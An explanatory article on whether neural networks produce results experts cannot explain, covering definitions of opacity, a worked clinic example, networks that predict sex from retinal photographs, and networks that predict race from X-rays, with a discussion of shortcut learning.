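# Do AI systems already produce results that human experts cannot explain? Cases from machine vision, genetics and neuroscience

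## What does it mean to say that experts cannot explain a result?

Computer scientists and philosophers of science call a model opaque when people cannot tell why it gives the output it does, even with full access to its numbers. A model is any procedure that turns a description of a case into a prediction about it. The problem is most acute with neural networks, which learn their procedure from examples rather than being given it by a programmer. Researchers have trained such networks on medical images, DNA sequences and recordings of brain activity, and some give correct answers that specialists could not have reached by looking and cannot explain afterwards. One network, for instance, can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had never learned to do.

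### How a network reaches its answer

A network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels or a patient's age, test results and past diagnoses. The numbers go to a layer of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, for example one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results become the input of the next layer, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for cancer. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), compares the weights with the judgement of a physician who considers a patient's age but gives it less importance than a known blood marker of the disease. A network with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions of weights.

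Nobody chooses those weights by hand. They usually start as random numbers, and training changes them. The training program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. In the notation of Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, simplified here, the step for one weight is:

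new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. For example, a network with a single weight w might predict 2w when the right answer is 6. At w = 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope there is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves w up to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3. A real network does this for all its weights at once, and the slope for each weight can depend on the current values of all the others. Afterwards, the researchers test the network on examples they kept out of training.

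The most common performance score in the medical literature is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982), showed that it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and an uninformative test gives 0.5, according to *Diagnostic tests 3*, a note on medical statistics. If two sick patients score 14 and 9, and five healthy ones score 12, 8, 7, 5 and 3, the sick patient has the higher score in nine of the ten possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.9. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. A clinic cannot use the AUC alone to decide at which score to start treatment.

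AUC measures reliability, or how well a model's predictions match what happens in the world. It does not show how the model produced its scores, and a model can be both reliable and opaque. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable, even for objects as remote as black holes, provided that other methods independently check its results.

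### Why the weights do not give the reason

Everything that determines a network's answer can be inspected, so someone with the weights and the image could work through the neurons layer by layer and arrive at the same classification. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), acknowledges this but points out that the person would still not know why the network had classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron had contributed. In a doctor's formula, we can interpret the number in front of "age" because we know what "age" means. A weight deep inside a network is harder to interpret because it multiplies the output of a neuron that responds to an unnamed mixture of other neurons' outputs.

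Researchers therefore talk about features, which are properties of the input, or patterns inside the network that stand for them, on which the output depends. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives an example from psychiatry. In the older approach, a psychiatrist helps choose features of a brain scan that matter to the field, such as the thickness of the cortex, and the model receives those measurements. A modern network builds its own features from patches of pixels, and it is hard to tell how it does so or whether they correspond to anything psychiatrists recognise.

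One response is to probe the network from outside with a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many of these explanations are attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For images, the scores make up a saliency map, which highlights the high-scoring pixels. LIME, a well-known method that Creel describes, fits a simple linear formula to the pattern of the network's predictions. Attributions can expose a bad model, such as a classifier Sullivan mentions that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But she also calls saliency maps general approximations that leave many dependencies inside the network obscure, so they raise the question of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes.

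### Definitions of opacity

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a definition made for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Study may overcome ordinary opacity, but a process is essentially opaque if the person, given human nature, could never know all of those elements. Humphreys holds that most of computational science is essentially opaque, because no person or group can follow so many computations. He thinks this has been new to science since the 1940s, although an essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) argues that scholars had long recognised this kind of opacity in nature, the mind and society.

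Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves "relevant elements" unclear. Scientists can know large elements, such as the state of a simulated climate at each moment, because they examine the output, but it is doubtful that every tiny element, such as a single addition, is relevant. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This fits trained networks better than a count of unknown steps does, because it allows for degrees and because someone could check every addition in a small network and still not know why it gave its answer.

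Creel asks what exactly a person would have to know, and separates three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that lead from input to output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run of the program, including the hardware and the data.

Any of these can be present without the others. Cosmologists knew which model they wanted two standard software packages to compute, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this, nor would it reveal faults in the data. Some courts use risk scores that count a defendant's earlier arrests. Where police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, only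 someone who knows how the data was produced can see the bias.

With a trained network, the gap is mostly in functional transparency. Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the one the network ends up with. Engineers know the first because they wrote it, but the second exists only as weights.

Stein and Raidl make a related distinction between prediction opacity and learning opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing how a trained model gets from an input to its output. Learning opacity is not knowing how training produced the model, and it persists even for designers who have the learning algorithm, settings, data and code. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment that compared two methods of drawing a network's random starting weights. The methods differed in a single parameter, but the network learned its task with one and failed with the other. In other experiments,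 the choice of starting weights changed the error on test data by up to 12%. Researchers can seldom predict such effects and often rely on trial and error. The disputed results in medicine, genetics and neuroscience mostly concern prediction opacity, because people already have a working network and want to know what it has found in the data.

### Four questions in one

In 2016 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York presented Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. Sullivan reports that they tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions, and that it predicted new diagnoses more accurately than competing models, including diagnoses of schizophrenia, which physicians find hard to foresee. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, said: "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". A remark like this can express several kinds of ignorance, and it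 helps to ask about each of them separately:

1. Can experts do the task themselves?
2. Can anyone say which features of the input the output depends on?
3. Can anyone say how the network combines them?
4. Can anyone say why those features go with the outcome in the world?

Each case section ends by answering these four questions. The answers for a single case can differ, as an invented example shows.

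A clinic wants to know which of its patients will develop a certain illness within a year. It has two numbers for each patient: age in decades, a, and the level of a blood marker, m, on a scale from 0 to 10. A statistician finds that the score a + 2m ranks the patients with an AUC of 0.9. An engineer trains a small network on the same records. Between input and output it has three neurons:

- neuron A computes a − m, or gives 0 if the result is negative;
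- neuron B computes m − a, or gives 0 if the result is negative;
- neuron C computes a + 5m.

The network's output is half of A, minus half of B, plus half of C. For a sixty-year-old with a marker level of 4, the statistician's rule gives 6 + 8 = 14. Neurons A, B and C give 2, 0 and 26 for the same patient, so the network's output is 1 − 0 + 13 = 14. The rule and the network agree on every patient, so they are equally reliable.

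*Can experts do the task themselves?* Suppose the clinic's doctors reach an AUC of 0.6 by examination alone, which is worse than either tool. A doctor who carries the rule on a card does as well as the rule. Doctors can't do the same with the network until someone extracts a rule from it. Whether experts can do a task depends on what they have had the chance to learn, so the answer may change within an afternoon. Being able to do a task is also a poor guide to being able to explain it, since people recognise faces without being able to say how.

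*Which features does the output depend on?* The rule lists them. For the network, the engineer can find out by changing one input at a time, without looking inside. If she holds age fixed and raises the marker by one point, the output rises by 2. If she holds the marker fixed and adds ten years of age, it rises by 1. Measured from zero, the attribution for the sixty-year-old is 6 for age and 8 for the marker. The same kind of probing reveals less about a photograph, because a bright patch on a saliency map shows where the network is sensitive but not whether the colour, the texture or the width of a blood vessel made the difference.

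*How does the network combine them?* A higher marker level raises the risk, but someone who reads the weights may conclude the opposite, because the marker enters neuron A with a weight of −1. Whichever of A and B is active, the two together contribute ½(a − m), and adding half of C gives ½(a − m) + ½(a + 5m) = a + 2m. One line of algebra recovers the rule because there are only three neurons. If the engineer had used a thousand, each switching on or off along its own straight line in the plane of age and marker level, those lines could cut the plane into as many as 500,501 pieces, each with a different sum. She could still plot the output against age and marker level and see a nearly flat, sloping sheet. She would then know the rule but not how the thousand neurons add up to it, which Creel would call functional transparency without structural transparency. She can draw the plot because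 there are only two inputs, and nobody could draw one for a network that takes a million pixels.

Neither the rule nor the network explains why those features go with the outcome. The illness may release the marker into the blood in its early stages, or doctors who already suspect the illness may prescribe a drug that raises the marker. In the second case, the marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but has no stable connection with what the tools are meant to detect. Both tools will then start to fail when the clinic changes its prescribing. Only evidence about patients, blood and drugs can show which explanation is right.

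Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and argues that it does more than opacity to keep scientists from understanding the world through their models. Her main example is a model so simple that Thomas Schelling, who invented it, ran it with coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and the board ends up segregated. Every step is visible, yet the model did not explain segregation in any actual city until researchers, many years later, found some evidence that people do move for such reasons. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out the view Sullivan opposes, that scientists cannot use a model to understand the world unless they understand the model.

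The clinic example partly supports both sides. The statistician's rule is completely transparent but leaves the cause of the illness unknown, as Sullivan would expect. Still, it gives the clinic's researchers a marker to study. If the clinic had instead trained a network on photographs of its patients and got the same AUC, the researchers would not know which link to test. Boge calls the resulting gap between scientific success and human understanding the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. He quotes a January 2020 comment on AlphaFold, the network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. A staff member of Foldit, an online game about protein folding, wrote that AlphaFold had improved the predictions without directly adding to anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

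## How did a network read a patient's sex from the retina, and can people learn to do it?

The network that tells men from women by the retina came out of research on heart disease. The retina is the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and a doctor can photograph it through the pupil. The picture, called a fundus photograph, shows the optic disc, a pale oval where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from it in wide arcs. The macula, to one side of the disc, gives sharp central vision and has a small pit at its centre called the fovea.

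Doctors estimate a person's risk of heart disease with calculators that combine age, sex, blood pressure, smoking and blood tests, but clinics often lack some of this information. A team at Google wanted to know whether a photograph of the retina could supply it. They reported their results in a preprint, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017), and a journal version followed in 2018.

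### Google's network

The team trained its networks on about 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 people. About 48,000 were volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, and the rest were patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. One network learned to predict sex and smoking, and another learned to predict the numerical measures. Both used a standard design with 22 million weights, and the team averaged the predictions of ten networks trained on the same data. It then tested them on 12,026 people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS whose photographs it had not used in training.

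| Predicted from the photograph | Networks | Guess without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Age (average error) | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error) | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index (average error) | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar (average error) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points |
| Current smoker (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.50 |

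The blood sugar figures come from the EyePACS patients and the others from UK Biobank. The photograph added little for body mass index and blood sugar. Another network predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a European risk calculator, although only 150 such events occurred in the test group. The result for sex was much stronger, and it was the same in both test groups, one mostly white and without diabetes, the other mostly Hispanic and diabetic.

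Later papers sometimes treat the AUC of 0.97 as a success rate for single photographs. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, for example, gives the probability of estimating a person's sex as 97%. But the AUC measures how often the network correctly ranks a pair of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, which is easier than labelling a single photograph. If the scores of men and women follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means that about 91% of single photographs would be labelled correctly.

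Doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s, yet Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, call the prediction of sex "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas". Ophthalmologists already knew that high blood pressure leaves marks on the vessels of the eye, so they could see how a network might estimate blood pressure from the retina. They had no such reason to expect a sign of sex, and little reason to look for one, since a doctor normally already knows the patient's sex.

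### Other teams repeat the result

At first, the only evidence for the finding came from one company's network. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated it. Korot and colleagues report that Dieck's team's own network identified the patient's sex correctly in 82.9% of photographs.

Korot's team, mostly clinicians, wrote no code. They used a Google service that automatically chooses and trains a network, and gave it 173,819 UK Biobank photographs of 84,743 people (the paper's abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs). The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on later UK Biobank photographs and labelled 86.5% of them correctly. One answer counted as an error matched the person's genetic sex, which differed from the recorded sex. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction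 for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, obtained an AUC of 0.94 in a study of 9,956 adults in Singapore.

Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera and treated many people with serious eye disease. Accuracy fell to 78.6%, mostly because the network was right on only 69.4% of the 108 photographs that showed disease at or near the fovea. It was right on 85.4% of the other 144, almost as often as on photographs from UK Biobank, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned some quirk of UK Biobank's camera. The lower accuracy on eyes with foveal disease also suggests that the fovea matters to the prediction, though this evidence is indirect because such eyes may look unusual elsewhere too.

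The team also tested the network on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. It still labelled 77% of them correctly, so whatever it uses must remain detectable despite a good deal of blur and bad lighting.

### Where in the photograph is the signal?

Poplin and colleagues tried to find out with attention maps, a form of saliency map. They could not draw these maps from their best networks, so they trained smaller, weaker ones. Ophthalmologists then examined 100 of the photographs with their maps, without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the samples and the vessels in 71%, according to later researchers quoting the journal version. The ophthalmologists also repeatedly noted the macula. These areas include every major landmark of the retina, so the maps narrowed the search very little.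 It is also uncertain whether the stronger networks used the same areas as the smaller ones.

Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) avoided the second problem by using a BagNet, a network that cuts the photograph into small patches, scores each one separately as evidence for "male" or "female", and averages the scores. Suppose four patches score +3, −1, 0 and +2, with positive numbers for "male". The average is +1, so the answer is "male", and the first patch contributed most. A map of these scores accurately shows how much each patch contributed, because the network's answer depends only on their average.

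The BagNet did as well as a network of the type Google had used, so a network can tell the sexes apart from small details, without the overall layout of the retina. The strongest evidence came from the optic disc, where patches mostly counted towards "male", and the macula, where they mostly counted towards "female". Like other saliency maps, the patch scores show where the evidence is but not what it consists of.

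An explanation that shows the feature itself would be more useful. *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology* (Ilanchezian, 2025) describes counterfactual images, which show how a photograph would have to change for the network to classify it differently. The thesis uses them for retinal diseases, and experts could not tell the best ones from real photographs.

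### From the network's explanations to features people can measure

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) at the University of British Columbia drew guesses about sex differences in the retina from the network's explanations, then tested them on new photographs.

They first trained their own network on 3,306 photographs. They used only healthy eyes, because the network could otherwise have inferred sex from a disease more common in one sex. They also flipped every right eye to look like a left one, so the optic disc and the fovea were in roughly the same place in every image. The network reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. A copy trained with shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the modest scores reflected a real relationship between the photographs and sex.

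To form hypotheses, the researchers used saliency maps, which again highlighted the disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. They then had a program gradually alter photographs to raise the network's score for one sex. Thick tubes like blood vessels appeared in photographs altered towards "male" and the disc stood out more sharply, while the disc faded in those altered towards "female". From these pictures the team derived 14 specific predictions, including larger discs and more vessel branches in men.

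Software then outlined the vessels in 100 new photographs and counted their branches and nodes, the points where vessels meet or end. The team also measured the disc and its surroundings. Nine of the 14 predictions passed this first test, and the team tested those nine again on another 400 photographs. The effect sizes below give the difference between the average man and the average woman, divided by the usual spread among people of the same sex.

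| Prediction | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel nodes in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter on the temple side in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
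| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel cover in the lower quarter on the temple side in men | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel cover overall in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect was smaller in the larger sample. In a sample of 100, a feature passes the test only if its measured difference is large, and chance makes some differences look larger than they are. The first test showed a clear difference in the size of the disc, but the larger sample gave no good evidence for it. Two of the five features that passed both tests, vessel length and cover in the upper quarter, only just met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

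Vessel cover in the macula also differed between the sexes at the 5% level in the first test, but the table for the second test does not include this measure. The paper acknowledges that its search did not explore the macula as a theme, even though earlier work had pointed to it.

### Teaching the features to ophthalmologists

Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with fundus photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, and had to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, and neither score differed reliably from chance.

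The training took about 15 minutes. Participants watched an illustrated presentation on the new features and practised on 50 pairs, with feedback after each choice. During practice, the ophthalmologists got 74.3% right and the non-experts 80.2%. They then judged another 100 pairs without feedback, and the ophthalmologists got 65.9% right and the non-experts 66.2%.

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, before or after training. The paper compares this with research by Biederman and Shiffrar on sorting day-old chicks by sex, where the hard part was also finding out what to look for. Professionals spend years learning that job, but beginners soon did as well as they did once the researchers had found a simple distinguishing feature and pointed it out.

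### Do the five features account for the network's accuracy?

People's scores on the paired test are easy to compare with a network's AUC, because an AUC is also the rate of correct choices between two cases. The trained participants chose correctly in about 66 pairs out of 100. The network that the hypotheses came from would get 66 to 73 right, Korot's about 93 and Google's 97. Delavari and colleagues suggest that, because people matched their network, they may have absorbed all the knowledge drawn from it. But that network was weak, most likely because Google's had about 540 times as many training photographs.

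The effect sizes allow a rough check. For a feature that follows a bell curve in each sex, with equal spread and an effect size of d, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The number of vessel nodes has the largest verified effect, 0.30, which gives an AUC of 0.58. If all five features were independent of one another, their combined effect size would be the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.55, and the AUC would be 0.65. In fact four of the five describe the same tree of vessels, and a tree with more branches also has more nodes, so the true figure is probably lower. An AUC of 0.97 requires an effect size of about 2.7. The five features therefore explain only a small part of what Google's network can do.

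By this estimate, the participants did at least as well as anyone could using only the five measurements. Practice with feedback may have taught them something the presentation left out, or the test pairs may have been easier than average.

The team also hasn't proven that the network uses these five features, because they compared the features with the patients' sex and not with the network's output. The engineer in the clinic example changed one input at a time and watched the result. The same test here would be to lighten the ring around the disc in a man's photograph and check whether the network's score moved towards "female".

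Yamashita and colleagues combined several features that ophthalmologists already measured, including the angles of the vessels and the colour around the disc, to predict sex, and reached an AUC of 0.78 in about 110 young adults. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later paper from the same group, lists the main differences. Women's retinas had more green and blue and a more oval disc, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. Delavari and colleagues object that the original study tested about 40 measurements on the same people without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

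Colour may also matter, and vessel counts do not measure it. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) examines RETFound, a retinal foundation model (a network trained on a large set of images and then adapted to particular tasks), on a task other than predicting sex. When the researchers evened out or suppressed colour, contrast and brightness away from the vessels and the disc, accuracy fell substantially from 80.6%. Painting over visible lesions in the same areas had little effect. The signal may come from pigment or fine texture, but it may also come from lighting and the camera. If networks that predict sex behave in the same way, a list of vessel features will never fully explain their predictions.

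More recent work on sex has pointed to regions of the retina but has not identified the features the networks use. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks to predict sex on 2,071 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes and reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The saliency maps centred on the macula in women and on the disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently. However, the BagNet had already shown a similar division in photographs mostly from UK Biobank, whose volunteers are generally healthy, so diabetes may not be the cause.

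### The four questions

Experts could not do the task themselves before 2023, and now they can to a limited degree. A success rate of 66% after 15 minutes of practice is unlikely to be the limit, and nobody knows how well an ophthalmologist would do after a month. Ipek Oruç, who led the Vancouver research, says in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that the shortfall from 100% suggests there are more differences to find.

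Researchers can name with fair confidence the regions of the retina that the output depends on, above all the optic disc and the macula. They can also name several features that differ between the sexes, but they have not shown how much any of them contributes to the output of the best networks.

The BagNet combines the results from its patches by taking a plain average. How it processes each patch remains opaque, as does all of Google's network. Korot and colleagues knew even less about theirs, because they built it with an automatic service and could not see which design it had selected.

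Nobody has established why those features go with sex. Body size is one candidate, since *Relationship between fundus sex index* found that people with more "masculine" measurements tended to have longer eyes. But size cannot explain everything. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, published in 2026, reports that women have thinner maculas even after adjusting for eye length. The same study found no sex difference in how densely blood vessels fill the macula, and earlier studies disagree on whether men or women have more. These density results neither contradict nor support the larger vessel trees that Delavari and colleagues counted across the whole photograph.

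Hormones are another possible explanation. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, also from 2026, adapted RETFound to estimate age in 71,343 people from UK Biobank. After menopause, women's retinas tended to look older for their age, and the links between this apparent age and their health became more like those in men. This is a clue about how the retina ages, but it does not explain why men's vessels have more branches. Research on mice has also found differences between male and female retinas, but *Quantitative proteomic profiling reveals sexual dimorphism in the retina and RPE* describes the molecular mechanisms behind such differences as unknown.

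## Why can networks read race from X-rays, and is the signal real?

Networks can also predict a patient's race from an X-ray. Radiologists had tacitly assumed this was almost impossible. When networks predicted sex from retinal images, researchers could at least expect the signal to come from the body. But race is a social category, and an X-ray's brightness, angle and framing depend on the machine, the person operating it and how ill the patient is. If any of these differ between racial groups, a network can use them, so accurate predictions do not show that it has found anything in the patient.

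### The result

Earlier work had found that networks diagnosing disease from chest X-rays wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients, although the networks received only the image. This suggested that the networks might be able to detect race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues tested this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) by training networks to predict race.

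The label was each patient's self-reported race. The team treats race as a social, political and legal category, and notes that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. It studied Black, White and Asian patients. It left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them inconsistently, and groups such as Native Americans because there were too few patients.

Most of the images came from three collections of about 225,000 chest X-rays each: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The team also used several smaller collections of other scans. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients.

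| Type of scan | Patients used for training and testing | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 208,991 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.91 (0.87 in another of the paper's tables) | – |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

The chest X-ray networks did slightly worse on Asian patients at other hospitals, where their lowest AUC was 0.91. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya's team suspects that the training method caused the low score, but could not check because it had no access to those images.

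The paper says that experts generally regard it as impossible to tell a patient's race from an X-ray. But it reports no test in which radiologists tried, so how badly they do is less certain than that suggests.

### The explanations the team rejected

Gichoya and colleagues tested suspected explanations in two ways. They either tried to predict race from the suspected feature alone, or removed the feature from the images and checked whether a network could still predict race.

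| Suspected explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Different diseases | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Cap the brightest parts of the X-ray, where bone shows | 0.94–0.96 |
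| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Predict race from all of them | 0.64–0.65 |

The networks also did about equally well on men and women, and on patients of different ages. The team had expected the networks to do better on older patients if they were detecting the effects of lifelong disadvantage on health.

Researchers also failed to trace the signal to one part of the image. For *Reading Race*, the preprint of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Networks trained with any one square blacked out still reached an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for telling White patients from the rest. Networks trained on a single square reached 0.81 to 0.88 if it came from the top or middle row, but as little as 0.60 if it came from the bottom row. When the team covered the areas that saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed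 at 0.67 or above in the published version. Networks also did better on the area outside the lungs than on the lungs alone, and best on the whole image.

Networks could still read race from low-resolution X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels, and networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels, which is too coarse to show a rib. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72.

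The team also trained networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps broad changes from light to dark and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter keeps edges and texture and removes broad shapes. Networks trained on either kind could predict race. Some of the high-pass images looked so empty that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

These tests rule out each candidate as the only source of the signal, but they are weaker evidence against a combination of sources. A network that can predict race from any one of six squares will lose little accuracy when one is removed. Similarly, a network may use bone when it is visible and something else when it is not. The team acknowledges that the capping test may also have left some bone in the images.

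When the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with the rejection of disease as an explanation. The paper lists this result in a table but does not discuss it. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for part of the drop.

### How a shortcut imitates a discovery

Most of these tests looked for a characteristic of the patient, but the network may have learned something about the image. Training rewards correct answers regardless of what they are based on, so a network can come to rely on a shortcut, like the drug-raised marker in the clinic example. This is called shortcut learning.

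*AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes how Zech and colleagues found that networks predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray came from, and it reports the same of networks built to detect COVID-19. A University of Washington team including Alex DeGrave and Su-In Lee investigated such COVID-19 detectors by training networks on image collections like those in the published studies. According to the trade publication HealthExec, the team then tested the networks on data from one hospital and from several, because a network that relies on real signs of disease should do well on both. The team's 2021 paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, concludes that the detectors relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease.

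Hill and colleagues provided a more absurd case, in which networks "predicted" aspects of people's diet from X-rays of their knees. A knee is unlikely to show what someone eats, but diet varies with age, sex and region, and an X-ray may contain traces of all three.

An invented example shows how a network can reach high accuracy by using a shortcut. A team trains a network to detect a disease in 2,000 X-rays, half from hospital A, where 80% of the patients have the disease, and half from hospital B, where 20% have it. The network learns to recognise a marker that staff at hospital A place in the corner of the image, but learns nothing about the disease. It classes every patient from A as sick and every patient from B as healthy. This is correct for 800 of the 1,000 patients at each hospital, so its accuracy is 80%.

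For the AUC, the 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients make a million pairs, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Ranking | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 800 × 800 = 640,000 | correct | 640,000 |
| A | A | 800 × 200 = 160,000 | tie | 80,000 |
| B | B | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | tie | 80,000 |
| B | A | 200 × 200 = 40,000 | wrong | 0 |

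The total is 800,000 out of a million, which is an AUC of 0.80. New X-rays from the same two hospitals would give the same result, so the usual test on images kept out of training would not reveal the problem. If radiologists could not see any sign of the disease in these X-rays, the team might well believe that its network had detected one.

Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC drops to 0.50. The accuracy stays at 80% in both, because 80% of the patients at A are sick and 80% of those at B are healthy, so a hospital that checked only the accuracy would miss the problem.

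### Is race prediction a shortcut?

Several tests can separate a real sign in the body from an artefact, which is a trace of how people collected the data. One is to test the network within a single hospital, and another is to test it at a hospital it has never seen. Gichoya and colleagues found that the race networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, and that the AUC barely fell at other hospitals, so the networks were not just recognising the hospital.

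*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos across hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The study attributes the race predictions to confounders, characteristics such as illnesses that are more common in one group. This is good evidence of a shortcut in heart ultrasound, but the argument does not apply to chest X-rays, where the race predictions do transfer.

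A network that passes both tests could still be using a shortcut that works in every hospital. Staff usually X-ray a standing patient from back to front. If a patient is too ill to stand, they bring a portable machine to the bed and take the image from front to back, which changes how the chest looks. If one racial group has more of these bedside images, the view helps predict race. Gichoya's team thought the Boston and Stanford hospitals had X-rayed all patients in the same way, "presumably independently of race".

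Later work casts doubt on this. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Lotter (2024) found technical settings, such as the X-ray view, to be major contributors to the detection of race. According to the title of Lotter's paper, mitigating these factors also "reduces underdiagnosis bias". Sutariya and Petersen give no figure for how much of the effect the settings explain, so a good deal of it may remain unexplained.

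Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a network could predict race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without knowing their positions. Sutariya and Petersen report that it could, so the shape of the ribs or heart is not necessary. But the pixel counts depend on the patient's tissue as well as the exposure and the machine, so the result is consistent with both a real signal from the body and an artefact of imaging.

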